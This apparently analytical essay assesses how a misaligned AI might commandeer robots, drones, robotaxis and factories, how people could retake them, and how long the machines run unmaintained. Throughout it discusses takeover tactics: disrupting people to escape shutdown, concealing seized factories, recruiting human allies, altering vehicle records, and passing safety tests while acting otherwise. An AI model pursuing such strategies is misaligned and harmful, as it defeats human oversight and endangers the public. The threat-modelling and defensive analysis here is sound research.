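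A video of a robot doing a job is weak evidence that it could do the job elsewhere. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, found that most demonstrations show robots trained for one task in one setting. Companies also edit videos or speed them up. Rivière and Denain advise against assuming that a skill will carry over to new objects or places unless somebody has shown that it does.

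They found that robots were reliable at simple handling work in controlled places. Roboticists they interviewed said that warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time at picking up varied items. Assembly was much less advanced. The closest example they found to a robot assembling flat-pack furniture was one that held planks in place while a person drove all the screws. No one had tried to have a robot connect the cables inside a PC case. Repairing a power station is more like these assembly jobs than like picking items in a warehouse.

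Longer trials are more informative than short clips. Salvador describes one at BMW's plant in South Carolina, and *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) describes another in China. Rivière and Denain review an hour of uncut video from Figure, and Physical Intelligence (2026) reports on robots that its partner Ultra runs in customers' warehouses.

| Robot | Work | Time | Result |
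|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 humanoid at BMW | Positioning sheet-metal parts for welding | About 1,250 hours in ten months | More than 90,000 parts moved |
| Xiaomi humanoids | Sorting parts | One eight-hour shift | 98% success by July 2026, up from 90.2% in March |
| Figure humanoid | Handling parcels | One hour | About 95% accuracy at a quarter of human speed |
| Ultra warehouse robot | Packing online orders | One full shift | 96.4% autonomy |

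The BMW robot moved an average of 72 parts an hour and worked about four hours a day, averaged over the ten months. BMW also added safety barriers and improved the plant's 5G coverage to accommodate the robot. Xiaomi took only four months to cut its failure rate from about one in ten attempts to one in 50. All four jobs consist of moving objects from one place to another, and none involves taking a machine apart and fixing it.

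Robots are usually three to ten times slower than people, according to Rivière and Denain, though they can work longer hours. A robot at a quarter of human speed would do five hours of human work in a 20-hour day, less than one person's shift. But the battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed and with 99% reliability, even though the attached cables bend and sag.

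Many robots that look autonomous also have people helping them over the internet. Ultra's remote staff step in when the model gets stuck. If 96.4% autonomy means a share of working time, each robot needed help for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One person could then look after at most 27 such robots, and only if no two ever needed help at once. Another company, 1X, offers remote experts to supervise its home robot during unfamiliar or complicated tasks. An AI that captured these robots would have to do the remote staff's job itself or keep the staff working.

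### Brains or bodies

In the debate described earlier, Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoids are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main limit is their ability to perceive, plan and control their movements, as she believes it was for driverless cars. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years, she would expect the robot route to self-sufficient AI to take longer. She also wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, the problem with hands would be cost, which tends to fall as production grows.

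Lee expects much slower progress because of his concerns about hands, batteries and repairs. He also suggests that some human abilities may need a different kind of technology. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody can build a machine that lands on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. No manufacturer knows how to make a steel and plastic finger that heals after a cut, as a human finger does.

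*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* makes the most detailed case against current robots. In it, Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot and has built humanoids since the 1990s, argues that dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of one broad type, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In one experiment, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

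Brooks thinks companies that train robots on videos of human hands are collecting the wrong data, because nobody has a good way to record touch, store it and play it back. He accepts that learning from huge amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language models, but in each case engineers already had good ways to capture and prepare the data. He also says that no one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. In 2025 he predicted that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

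Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots. So do the firms that disagree with him.

Brooks had cited 15 challenges set by his colleague Benjie Holson, including using a key and washing a greasy pan, as examples of what humanoids would have to master. Holson expected the hardest to take a year or more. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months, using simple grippers and cameras with no force sensing. Holson had thought that spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but a camera near the gripper can show how far the knife bends and the bread squashes. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

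However, the robots were unreliable. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%, after less than nine hours of data collection for most tasks. Holson warns that a different table, sock or lighting might make a robot fail. Two of the hardest tasks were physically impossible for the company's robot. For example, its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve.

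The clearest evidence for Cotra's view comes from comparisons in which only the software changes. When Physical Intelligence tried the same tasks with a vision-language model that had no earlier robot training, the model completed none of them. Figure's robots succeeded 56% of the time in unfamiliar homes with a model trained on the company's recordings of human behaviour, and 9% of the time with a model that had the same task training but not those recordings. The extra data could not have raised the success rate sixfold if the robots' bodies had been the main obstacle to those chores.

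Results on fine finger work give more support to Lee and Brooks. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released a model that can control a whole humanoid, including hands with five fingers. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says it can tie knots and seal plastic bags. But according to the company's own figures, quoted in eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, it sealed a bag in only 40% of attempts and screwed in a light bulb in 36%. The model succeeded at precise insertion 89.6% of the time when it controlled a different robot with a simple two-fingered gripper.

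Those results don't show whether the hand or the software is at fault. A hand with 22 independently controllable joints is much harder to control than a gripper that only opens and closes, so a better model might be able to do far more with the same hand. Better touch sensors might also help, because turning a bulb without jamming it requires feeling how much it resists. Figure seems to have decided that head cameras were not enough, since its newer robots also have cameras in their palms and touch sensors in their fingertips.

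Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that the BMW trial exposed reliability problems in the forearms and wrists of Figure's robots, and that the company redesigned its next model partly in response. Figure has since put 40 of the new robots in the same plant.

One could test the two explanations by having a skilled person operate the robot. If the person can do the job and the model can't, the software is the problem. If both fail, the problem is probably the body, although poor controls or a lack of force feedback may also be hindering the operator. In the shirt-folding test, the model and the operators did almost equally well, which suggests that for this job the software matched a person's first attempts. The operators might well have improved with practice, so the result doesn't show the best those arms could do.

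So far, the evidence supports Cotra for jobs such as sorting, packing and folding, where better software has greatly improved the performance of existing robot bodies. It leans more towards Lee and Brooks for jobs that involve small fasteners, tight spaces or judging force by feel, which are common in repair work. Brooks's prediction about profit is still unsettled, because a robot can complete a shift and still cost more than the worker it replaces. Like Lee's point about repair costs, it matters more for how many dexterous humanoids there will be than for what each could do.

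### What better software could add

Suppose 10,000 humanoids could each do 5% of the kinds of job at a power station, and a new model raised this to 40%. The update might take one night. But if the robots' hands were the limit, the new model would make little difference, and doubling the fleet to 20,000 would only add robots that could do the same 5%. Only about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold in 2025, so even a great improvement would start from a small base.

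Industrial arms are much more numerous. Foundation models can control robots without humanoid bodies, and Ai and colleagues suggest that robots could learn skills on cheap, light arms and transfer them to powerful industrial ones. Parada says that DeepMind's smallest new model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. An AI might therefore be able to retask some of the world's 5 million industrial robots without writing a separate program for each job. But somebody would first have to fit many of the arms with cameras, suitable grippers and a connection to a capable computer, and the arms would still be bolted to the floor.

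Shared models could make many robots both more useful and easier to command. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began to offer models that run on remote servers and control customers' robots. If one such service controlled robots from many makers, an AI that took over the service could control them all, which would make RAND's assumption about a single attack more plausible. Customers could stop the AI by disconnecting their robots from the service, unless the model ran on the robot itself, as DeepMind's smallest one does.

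Developers are also giving general AI models more of the planning. DeepMind's system uses one model to plan and talk to people and another to move the robot. Rivière and Denain report that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models, and that Elon Musk has said xAI's Grok will coordinate Tesla's humanoids. RAND, by contrast, suggested keeping the most general AI out of robot control. DeepMind tests whether its planner refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when unsure, but a misaligned planner might behave well in those tests and differently in actual use.

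## Destructive power and protection compared with weapons

Civilian machines are much weaker than weapons, but much easier to reach. Better software could let a captured machine do more kinds of work, but it can't make a delivery drone lift a heavier load or stop people from unplugging a robot arm. If an AI seized civilian machines openly, people would try to take them back, and the AI would have to hold them by force or do without them.

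### What delivery drones can carry

Axios' *Drone delivery's next challenge* (2026) gives the load and range of three leading American delivery drones, and Zipline's *Fact Sheet* adds the company's long-distance model. *Drone Saturation*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes the Garpiya-3, a military drone that China reportedly makes for Russia.

| Drone | Purpose | Maximum load | Range |
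|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon MK30 | Home delivery | 5 lb | 7.5 miles from base |
| Wing Hummingbird 8000-A | Home delivery | 5 lb | 12 miles from base |
| Zipline Platform 2 | Home delivery | 8 lb | 10 miles from base |
| Zipline Platform 1 | Long-distance delivery | 4 lb | 120 miles, there and back |
| Garpiya-3 | Attack | 110 lb | About 1,200 miles one way |

Delivery drones have short ranges partly because they have to fly home. Zipline's Platform 2 can fly 24 miles if it doesn't have to return. Multiplying load by one-way distance gives 192 pound-miles for Platform 2 and 132,000 for the Garpiya-3, nearly 700 times as much. The Garpiya-3's figure is about 275 times that of Zipline's long-distance drone. A seized delivery drone would also be carrying a customer's order, such as food or medicine, rather than explosives.

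Zipline says it makes a delivery every 15 seconds, which is about 5,800 a day. If each drone made 20 deliveries a day, fewer than 300 drones could make them all. Uber, which is investing in Zipline, wants to reach a million drone deliveries a day by the end of 2029. At the same assumed rate, that would take 50,000 drones.

### How many drones a war uses up

Ukraine's armed forces would use up 50,000 drones in about a week. They used an average of more than 200,000 a month in 2025, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study from the Australian Army's research centre. A Ukrainian officer gave a similar estimate in October 2025, of 7,000 to 9,000 a day (DroneXL, 2025).

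Estimates of production vary more. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, estimate that Ukraine made about 4 million uncrewed systems in 2025 and will make 5 to 6 million in 2026. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports the president's higher figure and his target of 20 million. Zelensky wants foreign money to expand production, which is a reason to prefer the lower estimate. Even 5 million is 100 times the delivery fleet that Uber's target might require.

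Drones in these numbers have not won the war quickly. They can make an area deadly to enter, but somebody still has to occupy it. Horowitz and colleagues attribute 75% to 85% of casualties near the front line to drones, yet one of the gains they highlight is 78 square miles that Ukraine retook over five days in February 2026, an area smaller than Waymo's service area in Los Angeles.

Most military drones also fail. Small Wars Journal estimates that 16,000 to 17,000 small drones are launched each day in the war in Ukraine, and that about 80% to 90% of them crash, break down or are lost to jamming or gunfire before completing their missions. CSIS found that when Russia was launching about 1,100 long-range Shahed drones a week, roughly 110 hit something. Ukraine's defence ministry says its forces destroyed more than 260,000 Russian drones from January to mid-August 2026, according to UK Defence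 Journal (2026), but nobody has independently verified that number.

A captured delivery fleet would probably meet much less resistance, at least at first, because ordinary cities have few defences against drones. Inside Unmanned Systems' *CNAS Report Calls for Urgent Investment in Counter-Drone Defenses* describes a think-tank study that found even the American armed forces' defences insufficient against threats ranging from commercial quadcopters to long-range attack drones. But if one military drone in ten gets through, having no defences to face would raise that share at most tenfold, which is too little to make up for differences of a hundredfold or more in numbers and in carrying capacity.

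### The energy of a robotaxi fleet

A robotaxi is far heavier than a delivery drone, so a collision with one can easily kill. A two-tonne car at 60 miles an hour has about 0.7 megajoules of kinetic energy, about what 170 grams of TNT releases. All 4,000 of Waymo's cars moving at that speed would together have only about as much energy as 700 kg of TNT.

KSE Institute (2025), a Ukrainian research group, says Russian forces fired 40,000 to 60,000 artillery rounds a day in 2022. If each shell contained 6 kg of explosive, the shells fired about every three or four minutes held as much energy as Waymo's whole fleet. A one-kiloton nuclear explosion, which is small for a nuclear weapon, would release well over 1,000 times the fleet's energy.

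Energy is a crude measure of harm, because a car can kill a pedestrian with a small fraction of its energy at full speed. But a larger fleet would not change the comparison much, since Waymo's target of 20,000 cars would raise the total to only about 3.5 tonnes of TNT. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026), so it makes more drones in two weeks than Waymo has cars.

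Even the largest arsenals would probably not kill everyone. Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, some people would survive and might rebuild (Vermeer, Scientific American). Driverless taxis and parcel drones could do only a tiny fraction of that damage.

### Disruption during a crisis

Captured machines could injure and kill people, as RAND's threat table suggests, but they would cause most of their harm by disrupting ordinary life, which a machine can do just by stopping or getting in the way. Disruption also affects people nowhere near the machines, because one blocked road can delay thousands of drivers. In the RAND "Robot Insurgency" scenario, the initial attack kills people in one city but disrupts life across the United States.

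A few hours of disruption could matter a great deal if an AI used the time to do something else. Suppose people need six hours to find and switch off the servers a misaligned AI runs on, and the AI needs eight hours to move elsewhere. If blocked roads and false alarms delayed people by three hours, the AI would escape, but a one-hour delay would not be enough. A few hours of disruption changes the outcome only when the two sides' timetables are this close, so it would not help an AI that needed a month to move.

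It could also lead governments to respond to the wrong enemy. Smith and colleagues report that participants in the RAND exercise wanted incompatible responses depending on who had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They also worried that other countries might take advantage of the confusion. The exercise shows how a fairly small attack could push two nuclear powers towards war, but not how often such confusion would arise, because the designers hid the culprit on purpose.

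Participants in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network as well, so officials would need another secure way to talk to companies and foreign governments. If the AI could also cut power, ordinary communications would be even less reliable.

### How people guard weapons and workplaces

Nuclear weapons have the strongest protection. Armed forces keep them behind several layers of fences and armed guards, and repeatedly vet the staff who handle them. American rules require at least two authorised people to be present when anyone has access to a weapon, and many weapons have locks that prevent detonation without a code from higher command. Armies lock ordinary weapons in armouries, usually store most ammunition elsewhere and count both regularly.

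Even strict rules for handling weapons can fail. In August 2007, a US bomber crew mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the country, and about a day and a half passed before anyone realised that the warheads had left their base.

Owners of warehouses, factories and vehicle depots mostly try to prevent theft and accidents. They rely on fences, cameras, staff badges and perhaps a few guards, who are often unarmed. Delivery drivers, cleaners and contractors come and go all day.

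| | Nuclear weapons | Small military drones | Warehouses and factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | Armed forces, in several layers | The units that use them | Few, and often unarmed |
| Checks on staff | Repeated vetting | Military recruitment and training | Ordinary hiring |
| Limits on use | Codes and a two-person rule | Usually a human operator | Logins and safety systems |

Fences and armed guards keep people away from weapons, but a misaligned AI would more likely reach them through a network or use permission it already had. The protections useful against such an AI are those that require a person to act, such as needing a second officer to take part or a code that no computer on the network holds. If armed forces removed those people to make decisions faster, as in Shulman's scenario of a government that hands its military to AI, the AI would control the weapons that the fences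 and guards protect.

Small drones are already harder to secure than older weapons. Molloy reports that more than 500 Ukrainian companies were making them by 2025, and an army that uses 200,000 a month can't put each one behind a coded lock. Operators still choose most targets, but some drones can finish an attack without them. Horowitz and colleagues describe a guidance system, the TFL-1, that keeps a drone on course after a person has chosen the target, even if jamming cuts the connection. As these systems spread, the easiest weapons for an AI to seize might be nearly as exposed as civilian machines, and far more dangerous.

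### Retaking a captured site

A lightly guarded site is easy to seize but also easy to retake. Workers who know a factory can stop its machines, and the electricity company can disconnect it. If the AI has its own generators, police can turn back the lorries that bring fuel and materials. An army could destroy the building. The factory can't move, and almost nothing inside it could keep a determined group of people out. Humanoid robots might bar a door for a while, but few exist, and they would face people with vehicles and guns.

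Bombing factories doesn't always stop production. CSIS argues that the best place to destroy a Shahed drone is on the ground and wants Ukraine to strike the factories that make them. But Horowitz and colleagues say Russia has tried this against Ukraine's drone industry throughout the war without meaningfully reducing production. They credit Ukraine's many small workshops, which make the industry hard to destroy because no single site is essential.

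An AI might copy this approach and spread production across hundreds of buildings. That could work for the flexible machine tools described earlier, but not for chipmaking, which needs large, specialised plants. Ukraine's workshops also have advantages that a rogue AI would lack, including an army to defend them, a population that wants them to succeed, and open borders with friendly countries. About 38% of Ukraine's drones still relied on Chinese components in 2025, so even this industry would be vulnerable to a blockade.

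Governments might hesitate to destroy captured property because workers could be inside, the owners would want it back, and the site might be in another country. Participants in RAND's exercise discussed counterattack options ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. In the two runs where they discussed the public's role, participants disagreed about whether civilians should help by destroying machines. Some thought the threat might justify it, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

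Mobile machines take more work to round up, but usually not for long. Los Angeles has more than 900 Waymo cars. If 100 crews could each reach and disable one every half hour, they would finish in about four and a half hours. With 20 crews it would take nearly a day, or longer if traffic jams slowed them. The crew numbers and speeds are hypothetical, and the estimates assume that the cars don't drive away from the crews, but they suggest that a city would face about a day of severe disruption rather than a lasting occupation.

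Delivery drones are easier to find because they have to return to a known base to recharge. Wing expects to fly from more than 270 Walmart stores by 2027, and staff at each store could keep the drones from taking off again. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots should also broadcast their location and status so that people nearby can tell whether an approaching machine is harmless. These broadcasts would help crews find captured machines if the transmitter worked separately from the robot's main computer, because otherwise an AI could switch it off or make it send a false status.

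### Why force and production need each other

An AI that seized weapons could use force within minutes, but without factories it would run short of ammunition and spare parts. Factories with the right tools and materials can make both, as well as power equipment and more weapons, but only while somebody keeps them running and keeps attackers out. An AI that openly seized factories without weapons would probably lose them before they had made anything useful.

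Ukraine's drone industry shows how much force factories can produce when an army protects them. According to Molloy, seven companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million, so output doubled roughly every four months on average. A Shahed-type attack drone costs $20,000 to $50,000, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which is about the price of a new car. An AI with secure factories would therefore gain far more force by making weapons than by capturing taxis, but it would first have to keep those factories safe for months or years.

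Vermeer's climate scenario has the same weakness. An AI could make the Earth uninhabitable by having industry produce a few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases. A thousand plants each making 100,000 tonnes a year would take three years to produce 300 million tonnes. Throughout that time, the AI would have to hide what the plants were doing or stop anyone from closing them.

Commandeering civilian machines could fit into a takeover in several ways, depending on what protects them:

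| Commandeering combined with | What protects the machines | What could end the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | Surprise, for a few hours or days | Owners and police disconnect the machines |
| Weapons | The threat of force | A stronger army, a blockade or a lack of repairs |
| Human allies | Guards, workers, lawyers or soldiers | The allies change their minds or lose power |
| Concealment | The owner's legal rights and the local police | Someone discovers what the AI is doing |

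Commandeering civilian machines is least effective when an AI relies on it alone. It might be enough to cause a disaster or delay a shutdown, but an AI in control of several thousand cars and a million warehouse robots would have no good way to counter people who cut off the electricity. This supports Steckler's doubt that an AI could overcome every obstacle in a military takeover, at least if it starts with civilian machines.

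Weapons would help an AI hold what it had seized, but an AI strong enough to defeat an army would not need robotaxis to win. Civilian machines would be more useful to it afterwards, for transport and production. They might also distract defenders. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 5,131 launches that month, of which about 40% were decoys. Russia evidently finds it worthwhile to send drones that do no damage, provided defenders have to respond to them. Civilian machines could confuse defenders in the same way, although they would add little force.

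Human allies could provide protection much sooner than robots could. A government that valued what an AI offered might defend the AI's factories with an ordinary army, and a company might defend them in court. The allies would not have to know the AI's aims. The AI would again have to keep people loyal or unaware, but it would not need captured machines to fight.

Concealment may be the form of protection that takes the fewest resources. While a factory that an AI has seized still appears to be working for its owner, its guards keep strangers out and police arrest anyone who tries to sabotage it. Karnofsky's suggestion that human allies could hold an AI's property in their names also depends on concealment. The AI loses this protection once people understand what is happening, so it would want to have weapons or reliable allies by then.

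### Warning time and past shutdowns

A seized missile could leave people only minutes to respond. A fleet that stopped obeying might give no warning, but it would do its damage over hours, while people were already acting against it. A captured factory that needed new tooling could take months to become dangerous. In the earlier example, the conversion takes 16 weeks after the takeover, which leaves plenty of time to cut a power line if people know they need to.

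In past emergencies, authorities and companies have usually stopped machines by giving an order. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, American air traffic controllers ordered thousands of civilian aircraft to land and cleared the airspace in under three hours. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, 22 days after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later. In October 2025 Amazon briefly paused drone deliveries near Phoenix after two of its drones hit a crane.

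In the most recent case, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered a freeway construction zone in California on 5 November 2026, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the state banned the company's driverless cars from freeways the following Wednesday, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in every market the same day, although the ban applied only in California. It kept operating on city streets.

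These cases show that people can ground a fleet within hours or days, and one regulator's decision can affect a company's operations across the country. But each halt worked because pilots or companies obeyed. If an AI controlled the fleet and ignored the order, authorities would have to cut the cars' connections, close the depots and deal with the vehicles still on the road. None of these cases tested that, and participants in RAND's exercise doubted the government could do it well.

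The Waymo case also shows how long people can take to decide that a problem is serious. Similar incidents had happened on 18 May. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026), the company recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, but its cars entered construction zones again in November. Everyone involved reasonably treated the incidents as faults in the driving software. If a misaligned AI ran a fleet, its early misbehaviour might also look like a software fault, and investigators would depend heavily on vehicle records that the AI might be able to alter.

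## How long the machines run without human maintenance

Even if nobody retook a captured machine, it would eventually stop without human maintenance. A robotaxi might last less than a day, a factory arm many months and a computer chip several years. The table gives rough times, assuming people suddenly stopped working but left every machine intact. Most of the figures come from normal operating practice, because nobody has tested this scenario.

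| Time without people | What starts to fail | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Robotaxis that need remote help or have a door open | Incidents in service |
| Hours | Robotaxi batteries | Several charges a day |
| Hours to weeks | Warehouses and factories that jam or run out of supplies | Varies widely by site |
| One to three days | Data centres on backup generators | Typical fuel stocks |
| Days to months | Power stations that burn gas or coal | Typical fuel stocks |
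| One to three years | Backup batteries and gearbox grease in robot arms | Typical service schedules |
| Five to seven years | AI chips | AI Impacts' estimate |

### What robotaxis need each day

Each Waymo car needs charging several times a day, and Electrek reports that people still do most of the plugging in. Depot workers also park the cars, collect their data, fix faults and clean up after passengers. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports about 70 staff per depot. Herger's *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026* (2026) reports about 200 cars at one site. If that site has typical staffing, it has about one worker for every three cars. A 40-hour job covers just under a quarter of the week, so perhaps 17 of the 70 would be there at any one time, or one for every 12 cars.

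Far fewer people help the cars remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any given time in February 2026, or one for every 43 of its 3,000 cars. Chinese regulators long required about one for every three, according to Human Progress, though they have since relaxed the rule. At Waymo's ratio, the 20,000 cars that DiMauro reports it is planning would need about 470 assistants on duty.

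Remote assistants answer questions from the car, such as which way to go around an obstacle, but they don't drive it, and the car can reject their advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told Senator Edward Markey that a lorry will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers. Waymo told him that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant responds, and can find a place to pull over if they lose the connection.

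An AI could probably replace the remote assistants more easily than any other workers, since their job is mostly to look at camera images and answer questions. It could also answer every car at once, but it could not plug in a charging cable remotely. Even an open door can immobilise a car. *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Waymo has paid people up to $24 to shut one.

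A captured fleet would need less care than a taxi service because it would have no passengers to leave doors open or dirty the seats. Charging may also stop depending on people. Latam Mobility's *Dutch Engineering Outpaces Tesla and Waymo* describes a Rocsys robot, due in 2027, that moves along a rail and can charge up to ten cars. Rocsys claims that the robot plugs in successfully 99.9% of the time, according to InsideEVs. Tesla's Cybercab uses wireless charging instead.

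A fleet that charged itself could run until its tyres or other parts wore out. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, told Fortune (2026) that people still rotate the tyres and work on the vehicles. A set of tyres good for 30,000 to 60,000 miles would last six months to a year at the 170 miles a day estimated earlier for Waymo's California cars.

### The San Francisco power cut

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 was the closest thing to a test of a robotaxi fleet without its normal support. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025), and a backlog of requests to remote staff left many Waymo cars stalled.

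Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. According to its timeline, the company began recalling cars at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for help rose far above the usual number, and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the other cases, of which there were at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. The 96% figure is weak evidence that the cars could have managed alone, because remote assistants were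 still answering requests, though more slowly than usual.

The city's account is less favourable. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most were reported between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

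During the power cut, Waymo's cars could cope much of the time with junctions where the traffic lights were out, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But there were too few remote assistants to keep up with the cars' requests for help. Waymo has since added a way to tell its cars that a region has lost power, which should reduce the number of requests. An AI acting as the remote assistant might avoid the backlog altogether. The power cut was too short to test what happens when nobody charges or repairs the cars, and Waymo's depot and recovery crews were still at work.

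On 4 July 2026, Waymo robotaxis ran out of charge after fireworks in the same city. More than 30 were stuck for hours in a parking area, according to KQED. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that several ran out of charge while idling in traffic and crews had to tow them away. The flat batteries would have stopped an AI from moving goods with those cars but not from blocking a road with them, since a flat car is harder to move than a working one.

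### Jams and worn parts

Warehouse robots travel on smooth floors and can usually drive to a charger by themselves, so they avoid the robotaxi's main problem. But items fall off shelves and boxes catch on conveyors. Amazon employs people to pick up fallen items from the robots' floor, wearing vests that signal the robots to slow down or steer clear.

Companies rarely publish how often their robots jam, but even rare jams can idle much of a warehouse within a day. Suppose a robot arm picks 600 items an hour and needs a person once in every 10,000 picks. It will run about 17 hours on average between stops. In a warehouse with 100 such arms, one will stop about every ten minutes at first. If nobody restarts them, half of the arms will be idle after about 12 hours, or sooner if a jam blocks a conveyor that several arms share.

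The tools on a factory robot wear out long before the robot does. The copper caps on a spot-welding gun typically last a few thousand welds, so a robot making ten welds a minute could use up a 3,000-weld cap in five hours. Some plants change the caps automatically, but somebody has to restock the changer. Suction cups also tear, and glue and paint nozzles clog.

The arm needs attention much less often. Makers quote averages of tens of thousands of hours between breakdowns, though at 50,000 hours a plant with 1,000 arms would still have a breakdown about every two days. A typical service schedule for an arm from the Japanese company FANUC includes fresh gearbox grease about every three years and new backup batteries about once a year. The batteries preserve the record of each joint's position while the main power is off. If they die, the arm can work normally until the next power cut, after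 which somebody has to realign it. A short blackout in the second year without maintenance could therefore disable many arms that had seemed fine.

The large batteries in electric vehicles lose capacity gradually. Many electric cars carry a battery warranty of eight years or 100,000 miles, and a robotaxi driving 170 miles a day would reach that mileage in about 19 months. Most batteries would presumably keep working after that, but the cars would have a shorter range.

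### Factories that run with the lights off

Some factories run for long periods with nobody on the floor, which engineers call lights-out production. In the best-known example, journalists reported in 2003 that FANUC's robots were building about 50 other robots a day and could work unsupervised for as long as 30 days. They reportedly stopped when there was no more room for finished goods, which lorries then took away. People presumably also brought in materials and serviced the machines between these periods, so the plant would still have needed human visits at least every 30 days.

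Staffing claims also depend on which workers are counted. Philips's shaver factory at Drachten in the Netherlands had 128 robot arms in 2012, and a reporter who visited that year found several dozen people on each shift, about a tenth of the workforce at a sister plant in China. Popular descriptions of the factory mention only nine workers, who check quality at the end of the line.

A more recent Chinese example is the phone factory that Xiaomi presented in Beijing in 2024. The company says it can run around the clock and make 10 million phones a year, with the key processes fully automated. At that rate, the plant would use about 27,000 sets of components a day. People elsewhere would still have to make and deliver those components, and "key processes" may not include repair or some of the loading and inspection.

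How long a plant can run unattended depends largely on which of its supplies runs out first:

**unattended time = the smallest value of (stock of a supply ÷ rate of use)**

Space for finished goods counts as a supply too. Suppose a machining centre has enough metal for 60 hours, room for 48 hours of finished parts and 40 cutters that each last 45 minutes. The cutters will run out after 30 hours, so the machine will stop then even if nothing breaks. A bigger tool magazine or a robot that fetched new cutters from a store would keep it running longer. Companies have had little reason to plan for months of operation without people, because sending a person once a day is cheap. An AI that prepared a plant in advance could probably make it run unattended for longer than its owner ever needed it to.

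### Power stations and data centres

None of these machines will run for long without electricity. An AI might be able to do much of the work in a power station's control room, but people also deliver fuel, remove ash and repair pumps. Typical American figures differ greatly by type of plant:

| Power source | Fuel on site | Usual staff on site |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | Little or none, as it arrives by pipeline | A few dozen |
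| Coal | Often two or three months' supply | A hundred or more |
| Nuclear | 18 to 24 months between refuellings | Several hundred |
| Wind and solar | None needed | Often nobody |

A power plant can shut down before its fuel runs out. A nuclear reactor has enough fuel for more than a year, but its safety systems are likely to shut it down much sooner if faults go unrepaired. Wind turbines usually need a service once or twice a year and can run unattended in between, so an AI that needs little power might do best with wind, solar and batteries. It would also need the power lines to keep working. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and helped start a blackout that affected about 50 million people.

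Data centres have backup generators, typically with fuel for one to three days. If the outside electricity supply holds, the computers can last much longer. In 2018 Microsoft sealed a data centre in a steel cylinder and sank it off Orkney in Scotland. Nobody touched the equipment for two years, and only eight of the 855 servers failed. That is the best evidence that computers can run without maintenance, but conditions were unusually good. The cylinder held dry nitrogen, seawater cooled it, and people on land kept its electricity and network connection working.

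AI chips run hotter and fail more often than ordinary servers. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, Meta traced 220 unexpected interruptions to faulty chips or their memory. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would have such a fault in a year. If every fault were permanent and the rate stayed the same, 62% of the chips would still work after five years. The true figure might be higher, since a restart can clear some faults, or lower if chips fail faster as they age.

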